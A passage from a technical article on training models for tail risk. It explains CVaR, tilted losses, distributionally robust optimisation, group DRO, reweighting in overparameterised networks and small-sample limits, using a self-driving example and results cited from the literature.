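| Objective | Before the change | After the change | The change is an improvement if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.058 | 0.152 | never |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 0.85 | 0.37 | α is below 6.1% |
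| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.105 | 0.153 | t is above about 1.2 |
| Average + λ · CVaR at 1%, λ = 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.189 | λ is above about 0.2 |

At t = 1 the animal cases have 49 times their plain weight, yet the tilted loss still rules out the change. Li and colleagues chose positive values of t by trying eight, from 0.1 to 200, on held-out data. The chosen t therefore depends on how success is measured on that data. If the measure is average accuracy, the chosen t may do little for the tail.

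### The worst case over reweightings

CVaR and the tilted loss are both forms of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which means minimising the worst average loss over a specified set of distributions near the data. In the dual form of CVaR, this set contains every reweighting of the sample that gives no example more than 1/α times its original weight.

For the tilted loss, the adversary has no fixed limit but pays a price for moving away from equal weights. The price is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, divided by t:

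tilted loss = max over q of { Σ qᵢ · lossᵢ − (1/t) · KL(q, equal weights) }.

The table above gives the adversary's best weights at t = 1. The average loss under those weights is 0.251, and the penalty for changing the weights is 0.146. Subtracting the penalty gives the tilted loss, 0.105. A larger t lowers the penalty for moving weight towards the animal cases.

One can limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. With a limit of 0.146, the worst average loss is 0.251 and the corresponding tilt is again t = 1. Holland and Tanabe caution that the two versions are not interchangeable in training, because the tilt that corresponds to a fixed limit changes as the model changes.

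The DRO view also gives a guarantee for groups that nobody has labelled. The adversary can restrict the data to any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the sample, because this multiplies each member's weight by at most 1/α. The group's average loss therefore cannot exceed the CVaR. Holland and Tanabe give a version of this argument for a wide class of DRO objectives. At α = 1%, the guarantee covers the fog cases, whose loss of 0.5 is below the CVaR of 0.85, but not the animals, which make up only 0.1% of the sample and have a loss of 4.0. To protect a group that small, developers need an α of 0.1% or less, or labels that let them use group DRO, which a later section discusses.

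All these distributions only reweight the 10,000 recorded situations, so none of them contains an overturned lorry. A later section covers Wasserstein DRO, which lets the adversary alter the examples themselves.

### Training on the tail

Training on CVaR is straightforward with a small data set. Each step calculates the loss on every example, averages the gradients of the fraction α with the highest losses, and updates the parameters. The next step recalculates all the losses, because the update may have changed which examples are worst. Tilted training follows the same procedure but uses exponential weights instead of selecting the worst fraction.

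The method works poorly with the small random batches used to train large models. A batch of 100 driving situations contains on average one of the worst 1%, but about 37% of such batches contain none and so give the model no gradient. In the other batches, the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev multiplies the gradient of each tail example by 1/α, or 100. Training therefore alternates between no gradient and a very large one from one or two examples.

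Taking the worst example of each batch instead would give a gradient every time, but it would be biased. About 9.5% of batches contain an animal, 57% contain fog but no animal, and 33% contain only ordinary situations. The worst loss in a batch therefore averages 0.68, while the true CVaR is 0.85. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) derives limits on this bias for convex losses. The number of gradient calculations its methods need does not grow with the size of the data set. On two image collections, they were 9 to 36 times as efficient as methods that use all the data at each step.

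Another solution is to draw tail examples more often. Curi, Levy and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, treat the dual form of CVaR as a game between a learner, which adjusts the model, and a sampler, which plays the adversary. At first every example has the same probability. The sampler draws one, and the learner takes an ordinary gradient step on it. The sampler then divides the example's loss by the probability of drawing it and raises the example's score exponentially in the result. The division compensates for the fact that some examples rarely come up. Finally, the sampler turns the scores w into new probabilities,

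qᵢ = (1/(αn)) · c·wᵢ/(1 + c·wᵢ),

where c is a constant that makes them add up to 1. The last fraction is always below 1, so no probability exceeds the adversary's limit of 1/(αn).

In the driving example, an animal case at first comes up about once in 1,000 draws. At α = 1%, this can rise to almost one draw in ten. The extra weight comes from drawing these cases more often, so each gradient keeps its normal size. In one of the image experiments, adaptive sampling reached 85% training accuracy after seven passes through the data, and plain training took nine. A smoothed version of CVaR on random batches took 21 passes, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula on random batches never got above 70%.

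Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* that a sampler that draws only from the current tail may keep choosing the wrong examples because it never rechecks the others. Their method gives every example a nonzero chance of being drawn. On a linear classification task with 20,000 artificial examples and a tail of 2%, it came within 0.01 of the best value in 14 steps, while a standard method took 444. However, each step used more gradients, so both methods calculated nearly the same total number of single-example gradients, about 170,000 and 180,000. The new method still needed far fewer loss calculations. Their convergence proof covers only convex problems, which excludes most neural networks.

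*Safe Start* argues that even when developers have a simulator, natural ways of adapting the sampling during training cannot guarantee a realistic running time with common forms of stochastic gradient descent. It proposes combining better sampling with conditions on how the optimisation begins. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates the CVaR from the complete sample of losses at each iteration instead of using small batches. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2023) reports running times for tilted losses that are two to three times those of ERM.

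### What the adaptive sampler achieved

Curi and colleagues tested the trained networks on new images from CIFAR-10, with these results.

| Training | Accuracy | CVaR | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94% | 2.49 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive sampling | 94% | 2.36 | 0.25 |
| Smoothed CVaR, random batches | 86% | 2.79 | 0.32 |
| Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, random batches | 59% | 2.02 | 1.32 |

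Adaptive sampling lowered the CVaR by about 5% without reducing accuracy. However, the worst classifier has the lowest CVaR. It ignores the image and gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, so its loss is log 10, or 2.30, on every image. Its CVaR is therefore also 2.30, which is better than that of the network with 94% accuracy. A model can do well on this measure by never being confident, and Curi and colleagues confirm that the formula led to nearly uniform predictions.

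The same thing happened with linear models, for which the formula works as intended, so noisy gradients are not the whole explanation. Curi and colleagues measured the CVaR at α = 1% on Adult, a set of census records with two income classes. Plain training gave an accuracy of 85% and a CVaR of 3.13. Adaptive sampling kept the accuracy at 85% and cut the CVaR to 1.95, while the average loss rose from 0.32 to 0.37. The formula cut the CVaR to 0.70, but accuracy fell to 71% and the average loss rose to 0.69, the same loss as a model that always gives each class a probability of 50%.

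The adaptive method thus stopped far from the lowest CVaR the model could reach, which made it more useful. It may have stopped there partly because Curi and colleagues chose the classification settings that gave the highest accuracy on validation data. This in effect struck a compromise between average loss and tail loss, as λ does in the regularised objective.

The method helped more when the mix of classes changed between training and use. Curi and colleagues removed most of the larger class from the training data of eight two-class data sets, reducing it to 10% of the training examples, and left the test data unchanged. With α = 10%, adaptive sampling raised accuracy from 50% to 84% on a set of gene sequences and from 69% to 77% on spam emails, but made no difference on German credit records. Repeating examples of the rare class until both classes were the same size, then training on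 the plain average loss, worked about as well on several of the data sets. Unlike CVaR, this requires developers to know which class is under-represented.

Curi and colleagues also made the classes of CIFAR-10 uneven in size and trained two kinds of network. Adaptive sampling clearly beat plain training with VGG-16, an older design, but performed similarly to it with ResNet-18. They suggest that a network with enough capacity fits every training example, so all its losses are close to zero, as are their average and CVaR.

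## When the weights leave the trained model unchanged

The suggestion about ResNet-18 applies to large networks in general. If a network can fit every training example, weighting those examples may not change the trained model.

### Why the weights drop out

Weights matter when a model has to compromise, as the driving model did between animals and ordinary roads. Suppose a larger network can reach a loss of zero on all 10,000 recorded situations. Its average loss is then zero under any weights, and so are its CVaR at any α and its tilted loss at any t. Losses cannot be negative, so no model can do better on any of these objectives. If every weight is positive, the networks with the lowest weighted loss are exactly those with zero loss on every recorded situation.

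Many networks may fit all 10,000 situations and still behave differently on new ones. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved that in linear regression with squared loss, the weights do not affect which of the perfectly fitting models training finds. Suppose a linear model has two parameters and one training example, with inputs 1 and 1 and target 2. The parameters (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit the example perfectly. Because the two inputs are equal, gradient descent from (0, 0) changes both parameters equally at every step and ends at (1, 1). A weight on the example changes the length of the steps but not their direction, so training still ends at (1, 1).

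The same reasoning applies to n examples and more than n parameters. Every step is a weighted sum of the n input vectors. If these vectors are linearly independent, such steps can reach only one point that fits all the data. Training therefore ends at that point under any weighting that brings the training loss to zero, even if the example weights change at every step. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one) with a 784-parameter model. Plain training, importance weighting and a method that weights whole groups all converged to the same parameters.

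The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks, but the proof assumes that each example's weight settles at a positive value. CVaR may violate this assumption, since it gives no weight to examples outside the tail.

### The maximum-margin solution

The logarithmic loss never reaches zero, so classification needs a different argument. A linear classifier computes a score from the inputs and chooses a class by the score's sign. The data are separable if some linear classifier gets every example right. On separable data, training can keep lowering the loss by making the scores more extreme, and the parameters grow without limit. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) first showed that the boundary between the classes approaches the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is largest.

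Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights cannot alter this limit. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copying an example does not change which boundary has the largest margin.

Suppose a model places scenes on a line, with one ordinary scene at 2 and one animal at 6. The maximum-margin boundary is at 4. If the score changes along the line with steepness a, an example at distance d on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of about exp(−a·d). A weight w turns this into

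w · exp(−a·d) = exp(−a · (d − log(w)/a)),

which is the loss the example would have if it were closer to the boundary by log(w)/a. The best boundary moves by half that amount. The table uses a weight of 989 for the animal, the inverse-frequency weight relative to an ordinary case.

| Steepness a | Best boundary with equal weights | Best boundary with weight 989 on the animal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3.31 |
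| 50 | 4 | 3.93 |
| 500 | 4 | 3.99 |

The weight has less effect as the scores become more extreme. Logit adjustment has the same weakness because it adds a fixed log(989), or 6.9, to a score that keeps growing.

Real training may stop long before the limit at which the weights lose their effect. In a linear model, the steepness grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the gradients shrink along with the losses. *Position* (2026) says that the theorem extends to some deep networks, and cites experiments on small images in which margins kept growing after the training error reached zero. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of how the weights lose influence during training.

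### Weights that fade during training

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) had already reported this effect in a network trained to tell cats from dogs. The network made 1,000 passes through 5,000 images of each animal, with weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number.

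The finished models also labeled individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. This comparison slightly overstates the weighted models' agreement, because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over nine runs for each weighting.

They found that the effect of the weights also faded in BERT, a pretrained language model, when they trained it to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, however, its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so they would still see an effect.

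Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the network predicted the other class more often, and weighting the loss did not correct this. An L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the parameters to the loss, restored some of the weights' influence. The penalty stops the scores from growing indefinitely, so the boundary in the example above would stay near 3.31 instead of drifting back to 4. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the scores and did not help. Byrd and Lipton object that the effect of a weight then depends on the strength of an apparently unrelated penalty, and that nobody has a principled way to set it.

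### Group DRO and strong regularisation

Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest average:

group DRO objective = max over groups g of (average loss in group g).

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, optimize it by keeping a weight for each group and raising that weight exponentially with the group's loss. In the driving example, the animal group would get most of the weight until its loss fell to about the level of the next-worst group.

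Sagawa and colleagues tested it on three tasks in which a shortcut works for most examples but fails for a small group. In Waterbirds, the network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, it has to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, it has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue. The table gives test accuracy on the group the network classified least accurately.

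| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, as the interpolation argument predicts. On Waterbirds it gained 17 points even though the training data was fit perfectly, so the argument does not fully describe what happens in a finite training run.

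Strong regularisation means an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one, or stopping after a few passes. Either prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it has to trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others. ERM then favours the larger groups and does even worse on the smallest one than before, while group DRO prevents this drop. With early stopping, average accuracy fell by one to three points. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

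Zhai and colleagues show why the regularisation has to be so strong. They prove that, for squared loss and very wide networks, if a regularised model still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most a constant times √ε. On the six digit images, all three methods reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1, and they reached different solutions only with a penalty of 10, which raised the training loss.

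Sampling each group equally often can achieve much of the gain in worst-group accuracy without an adversary. Sagawa and colleagues also tested this method, which on average has the same effect as inverse-frequency weights, and tuned the regularisation for every method. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for equal sampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

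Such gains may not carry over to every application. Zhai and colleagues cite two broad comparisons on more realistic data, in which reweighting methods mostly did no better than ERM, even with early stopping.

### Losses that preserve the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the shape of the loss rather than the size of the network. The logarithmic loss shrinks exponentially as the score z for the right answer grows, so multiplying it by a fixed weight soon makes little difference. They replace the tail of the loss with 1/z^α, where α is a positive constant unrelated to the α of CVaR. In the example with scenes at 2 and 6, setting α to 1 and giving the animal a weight of 989 puts the boundary at 2.12. The boundary stays there as the scores become steeper, because the added steepness multiplies both losses by the same factor.

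However, the right weight is no longer the ratio of target to data probability. Wang and colleagues analysed two clusters of points in a very high-dimensional space, one with τ times as many training examples as the other. With α = 1, they proved low error on a balanced test set for weights close to τ³, which is about 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 12.5% when the imbalance is severe.

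They also trained networks past perfect training accuracy on uneven numbers of cat and dog images and on a 2% sample of CelebA. With weights, the new loss beat the logarithmic loss by up to nine percentage points in test accuracy. Early stopping improved test accuracy for both losses. With early stopping, the new loss kept a statistically significant advantage on cats and dogs but not on CelebA.

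*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) keeps the exponential tail but multiplies the scores by a different factor for each class. If training multiplies the animal's score by one third, the animal must be three times as far from the boundary to reach the same loss. The boundary in the example then settles at 3. Kini and colleagues prove that for linear models this class-dependent margin persists, whereas the effects of ordinary weights and additive adjustments vanish in the limit.

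Multiplicative factors reduce the gradients of the rare class at the start of training. Kini and colleagues therefore combine them with additive terms that offset this effect. They tested the losses on datasets with 10 and 100 classes. The largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, and class sizes fell either gradually or in one step. They reported accuracy on balanced data.

| Loss | 10 classes, gradual | 10 classes, step | 100 classes, gradual | 100 classes, step |
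|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 72.6% | 67.3% | 40.5% | 40.1% |
| Additive (logit adjustment) | 80.8% | 78.2% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| Multiplicative | 79.6% | 73.3% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Additive and multiplicative | 80.8% | 79.1% | 43.5% | 46.5% |

The additive adjustment did better than the multiplicative one everywhere, although its effect should vanish in the limit. These networks were probably still some way from that limit, since training accuracy with one multiplicative setting was only about 93% after 200 passes. Kini and colleagues also tuned the losses on the same images they used to report accuracy, which favours the losses with more settings to tune.

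After 300 passes on Waterbirds, the results fit the theory better. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the plain loss, 70.1% with additive adjustments and 75.4% with multiplicative ones. Combining multiplicative adjustments with group DRO raised it to 79.9%. This is well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reached with tuned regularisation, so preventing the model from fitting the training data perfectly seems more effective here than adjusting the loss to work after it does.

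### Training twice and retraining the last layer

Group DRO needs group labels, which developers may not have. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first model's mistakes to find the difficult groups. It trains this model with ERM but stops early, because a model that fits every training example makes no mistakes on them. It then repeats each misclassified example several times in the data and trains a second model from scratch.

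| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO. On CelebA, it lowered overall accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%.

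Both CVaR and Just Train Twice emphasise examples with high losses, but CVaR keeps changing which examples it emphasises. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images and 19% of the mistakes made by Just Train Twice's first model. Their share of the high-loss examples that CVaR emphasised fluctuated between 1% and 10% during training. When Liu and colleagues updated the list of mistakes every 10 passes, worst-group accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when they updated it every 50. Replacing each mistake with a random image from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the first model mainly serves to identify groups, and the individual images hardly matter.

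The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below ERM. But 119 group-labelled validation images were enough to reach 86.9%.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko and colleagues retrain even less. They keep the features a network learned through ERM and refit only the final layer, using data with balanced groups. This makes sense if the network has already learned to detect the bird but its last layer relies too much on the background. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, and if the balanced data are new to the network, training has not already driven their losses to zero.

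*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) likewise trains the features and the classifier on separate parts of the data. The method compared favourably with group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text tasks. However, retraining does not remove the trade-off between common and rare cases, as the ImageNet-LT results showed.

### Language models and single-pass training

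Large language models see much of their training text only about once, so they cannot fit all of it. Even a perfect model would have a positive loss, since several words can plausibly follow "the deer crossed the". This uncertainty alone does not make weights useful, because a model that gave the true probabilities of the next word after every phrase would be the best under any weighting of the phrases. Wang and colleagues credit Shimodaira with an early warning of this kind in 2000. But real language models have limited capacity and training time, so weights can still influence which text they learn well.

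*Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, counts reweighting among the most prominent tools for choosing training data. *DataFlex* (2026), which presents a framework for adjusting data during training, describes a method by Sow and colleagues that gives high-loss examples more weight, and reports faster convergence and better overall performance. These results are evidence that the weights change the model, but they don't establish that it performs better on rare cases.

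Heavy weights can bring the old problem back for the rarest text. *XDoGE* (2025), a method for balancing languages, repeats a language's text several times in training if the language's target share exceeds its share of the corpus. If developers raise a language from 0.1% of the text to 2%, the model trains on each passage in that language about 20 times in a run as long as the corpus. The model may then start to memorise those passages while it is still far from fitting the rest.

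The negative results therefore still hold for networks that train until they fit their data, but do not show that weights are useless in general. Developers can check whether a network has fit the rare cases by looking at its training loss on them. In the driving example, this loss is 4.0 for animals, so extra weight can still reduce it. If the loss were near zero and the car still failed to brake for new animals, more weight on the same ten recordings would do little.

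### When answers count only as right or wrong

A different limit applies even to models that make many training errors. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, consider the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, then

CVaR of the 0–1 loss = min(1, error rate / α).

Suppose the driving model makes 40 errors in 10,000 situations. At α = 1%, the worst 100 situations are those 40 errors and 60 correct answers, so the CVaR is 0.4. The CVaR depends only on the number of errors, not on whether they involve animals or empty roads. The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest CVaR, and minimising CVaR offers no advantage.

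Training on the CVaR of the logarithmic loss, which distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake, may still help. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 17 points. Accuracy on a named group is also a different measure from the CVaR of all errors.

The result does not hold for randomised classifiers. Zhai and colleagues imagine five models that are each 90% accurate, with no example that more than one of them gets wrong. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%, because its errors make up the entire worst 10% of examples. If the system picks one of the five at random for each input, no example has more than a 20% chance of an error, so the CVaR falls to 0.2 while average accuracy stays at 90%. In this example, though, a majority vote of the five would be better than picking at random, because it would always be right.

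Their algorithm trains a series of models, each with more weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong, and then chooses the probability of using each model. On four data sets, its CVaR was well below that of ERM for small α and matched it for large α. With 30 models, training took three to six times as long as ERM. Improving performance in the tail reduced accuracy on the majority. The improvement also depends on the models making different mistakes, so if all of them miss the same deer, choosing among them at random does not help. Zhai and colleagues add that people could exploit the randomness, for example by reapplying for a credit card until one of the models approves them.

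## Learning from a handful of tail examples

Even when weights change the trained model, they add no new recordings. A model trained to minimize the average loss on the worst fraction α of n examples learns from about nα of them at a time. In the driving example, that is 100 recordings at α = 1% and ten at α = 0.1%. The worst cases change during training, so more recordings than this influence the finished model to some extent. But developers have only 100 or ten recordings with which to measure that model's tail loss or compare it with another model's.

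### The nα rule

An average of m independent losses has a typical error equal to their standard deviation divided by √m. CVaR averages only about nα of the n losses, so its error shrinks as 1/√(nα), while the error of a plain average shrinks as 1/√n. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (Deo and Murthy, 2023) gives an example from finance. An investor dividing money among 100 stocks to minimise CVaR at α = 2.5% needs about 14 years of data for a relative error of 10%. With one observation per trading day, that is about 3,500 observations, of which fewer than 90 are in the tail.

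A simulator can ease the shortage of tail examples by generating them on purpose. In a *Safe Start* experiment on estimating an extreme quantile, ordinary gradient descent needed batches 10,000 times as large to be as stable as a method that deliberately generated tail cases. Developers who have only a fixed set of recordings cannot generate new cases this way.

Mansouri (2026), in *The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning*, worked out how the rule changes under differential privacy. This is a guarantee that replacing any one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Methods usually achieve it by adding enough random noise to hide the effect of a single record. If losses range from 0 to L, one record can change a plain average by L/n but a CVaR by L/(nα), so CVaR needs more noise. The best achievable error, up to a constant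 factor, is

L × (1/√(nα) + 1/(εnα)),

with a maximum of L. The table gives the two terms for 10,000 recordings as percentages of L, without the constant factors.

| α | Examples in the tail | Sampling error | Privacy error, ε = 1 | Privacy error, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 32% | 10% | 100% |

The privacy term is larger than the sampling term when the tail has fewer than 1/ε² examples. Choosing the best of 1,000 models, rather than measuring the CVaR of one, multiplies the sampling term by about 2.8 and the privacy term by 7.6.

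Mansouri's proof that no private method can avoid this error compares two populations. Suppose one fleet never has a loss, while another has the maximum loss L in one situation out of 1,000. Their CVaRs at α = 1% are 0 and 0.1L. Samples of 10,000 recordings from the two fleets differ in only about ten recordings. With ε = 0.1, changing ten recordings alters the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e (about 2.7). A private method will therefore often give similar answers for both fleets and be wrong by at least 0.05L for one of them.

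These rates assume that losses have a maximum, but the logarithmic loss has none. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, studied heavy-tailed losses, whose extremes can be so large that the variance is infinite. They assume only that the average of the losses raised to some power k, between 1 and 2, is finite. The error is then of the order

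(1/α) × (1/n)^(1 − 1/k),

and they prove that no method can do better in general. At k = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for bounded losses. Going from α = 1% to 0.1% makes the error ten times as large instead of about three times.

### When one example decides

With so few examples in the tail, a single one can determine which model has the lowest CVaR. Suppose again that nine of the ten recorded animals are deer and one is a horse. Model A has the losses given in the first section. Model B has a loss of 0.06 on ordinary situations, 0.5 on fog, 4.2 on deer and 1.0 on horses. The table compares them on this sample and on another where a tenth deer replaces the horse.

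| | Nine deer and a horse | Ten deer |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, model A | 0.0585 | 0.0585 |
| Average loss, model B | 0.0682 | 0.0685 |
| CVaR at 0.1%, model A | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| CVaR at 0.1%, model B | 3.88 | 4.20 |

CVaR selects model B if the sample includes the horse and model A otherwise, while ERM selects A in both cases. On the road, B has the lower CVaR if horses make up more than a sixteenth of the animals. If their true share is a tenth, 35% of samples with ten animals contain no horse, so CVaR selects A, the wrong model. With 100 animals from 100,000 situations, the chance of a wrong choice is still about 12%.

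Mulumudi and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed losses, a single example can change which model is chosen even if one model is clearly better in the population. In their construction, model B is usually slightly worse than model A but much better on a narrow range of extreme cases. These cases are so improbable that they hardly affect the true CVaR, and most samples contain none. If a sample contains exactly one, B has the lower CVaR, and replacing that example with a harmless one switches the choice back to A. The probability of drawing such a sample is at least a constant times n^(1 − k)/(log n)².

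The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because this probability falls as the sample grows and the losses in the construction depend on the sample size. It also doesn't show a difference between CVaR and ERM, although Mulumudi and colleagues present the instability as one. So many losses in their construction are zero that each model's CVaR is its average loss divided by α. The same example would therefore also make ERM switch models. The driving case is better evidence of a difference, because the ordinary situations keep ERM's choice fixed.

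The threshold where the tail begins can also be unstable. In the driving data, no loss lies between 0.5 and 4.0. With ten animals, the VaR at 0.1% is 0.5, but replacing one ordinary scene with an eleventh animal would raise it to 4.0. Mulumudi and colleagues show that such jumps can occur when few losses lie near the threshold, and that small changes in the data then have a larger effect on the chosen model.

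### Rare cases and wrong labels

Labelling errors can also easily fill a tail of ten examples. Suppose, as in the first section, that ten ordinary scenes have the wrong label and the same loss as the animals, 4.0. At α = 0.1%, the tail can at first be any ten of these 20 recordings. As the model learns to handle animals, its loss on them falls, but its loss on the mislabelled scenes stays high unless it memorises the wrong labels or gets worse at ordinary scenes. The tail soon contains only mislabelled scenes, and the objective gives them all its weight.

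In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much such examples matter. They used COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, with 5,049 training examples. CVaR and a related form of DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. Both DRO methods performed well and were stable on the remaining data.

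This does not show that the removed examples were errors, since the procedure would also remove difficult but correct ones. A second test is more convincing because the researchers knew which labels were wrong, having flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data. The flipped labels affected ERM only slightly but made both DRO methods much worse and less stable.

Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), discards the examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. The table shows accuracy on the worst group for COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and a set of online comments.

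| Training | COMPAS | CelebA | Online comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |

DORO improved on CVaR in all three cases, although the 95% confidence intervals for the online comments overlap. Training was also steadier than with CVaR. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average accuracy from one pass to the next was 11.5 points with CVaR, 4.0 with DORO and 0.7 with ERM.

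Discarding the examples with the highest loss works only if the rare cases are not among them. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest when DORO discarded 0.5% of the examples, and it fell when DORO discarded more. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so DORO could not have discarded all of it at once at that setting. In the driving data, discarding 0.5% would remove 50 recordings, including all ten of animals. Most of the worst 1% of the remaining recordings would then be of fog.

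Zhai and colleagues also found that the best α on CelebA was far above 0.8%; with DORO, it was 25%. The guarantee described earlier for unlabelled groups no longer holds with an α that large, but the larger α provides more examples and probably dilutes the wrong labels. They also needed group labels on the validation data to choose the best model, and none of the alternatives they tried was satisfactory.

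Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that nobody has proved that the DORO algorithm finds a model close to the best one. They call DRO with CVaR the opposite of robust estimation, because it puts all its weight on the largest losses. They prove such a result for their own method, for linear models and a different form of DRO. The method replaces the averages used in training with estimates that a small share of corrupted examples cannot change much. But genuine examples with very unusual inputs also count as outliers in the proof.

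Mulumudi and colleagues' robust version of CVaR has a similar drawback. It splits the sample into blocks, caps extreme losses, and takes the median of the blocks' results. If developers split the driving data into 50 blocks, at most ten would contain an animal, so the median would normally come from a block without one. The method is also impractical for models with many parameters.

### Negative tilting

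A tilted loss with negative t gradually reduces the weight of high-loss examples instead of discarding them. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gives a reliable estimate of the average loss even with heavy tails, provided t approaches zero as the sample size n grows. For losses with finite variance, t should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. With 10,000 recordings and a proportionality constant of 1, t is −0.01. An animal case with a loss of 4 then keeps 96% of the weight of an ordinary case, while an example with a loss of 400 keeps 2%.

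A mild tilt can therefore protect training from a faulty sensor reading with an enormous loss, while only slightly reducing the weight of the animal examples. But a tilt strong enough to suppress wrong labels with a loss of 4 would suppress the animal examples equally.

*Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) demonstrates the conflict with two artificial tasks in which 10% of the points follow a different pattern from the rest. In the first, the goal was to fit a line to the majority. A negative tilt recovered the correct line, and a positive tilt pulled it towards the other points. In the second, the goal was to detect the 10%. A positive tilt found nearly all of them but raised more false alarms, while a negative tilt missed about half. The researchers knew in advance whether the unusual points were a nuisance or the target, and they chose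 the sign of the tilt accordingly.

Developers without that knowledge need information other than the loss, such as a second opinion on the label. At α = 1%, the driving data have only 100 tail recordings, so a person can check every label.

### Calibration in the tail and elsewhere

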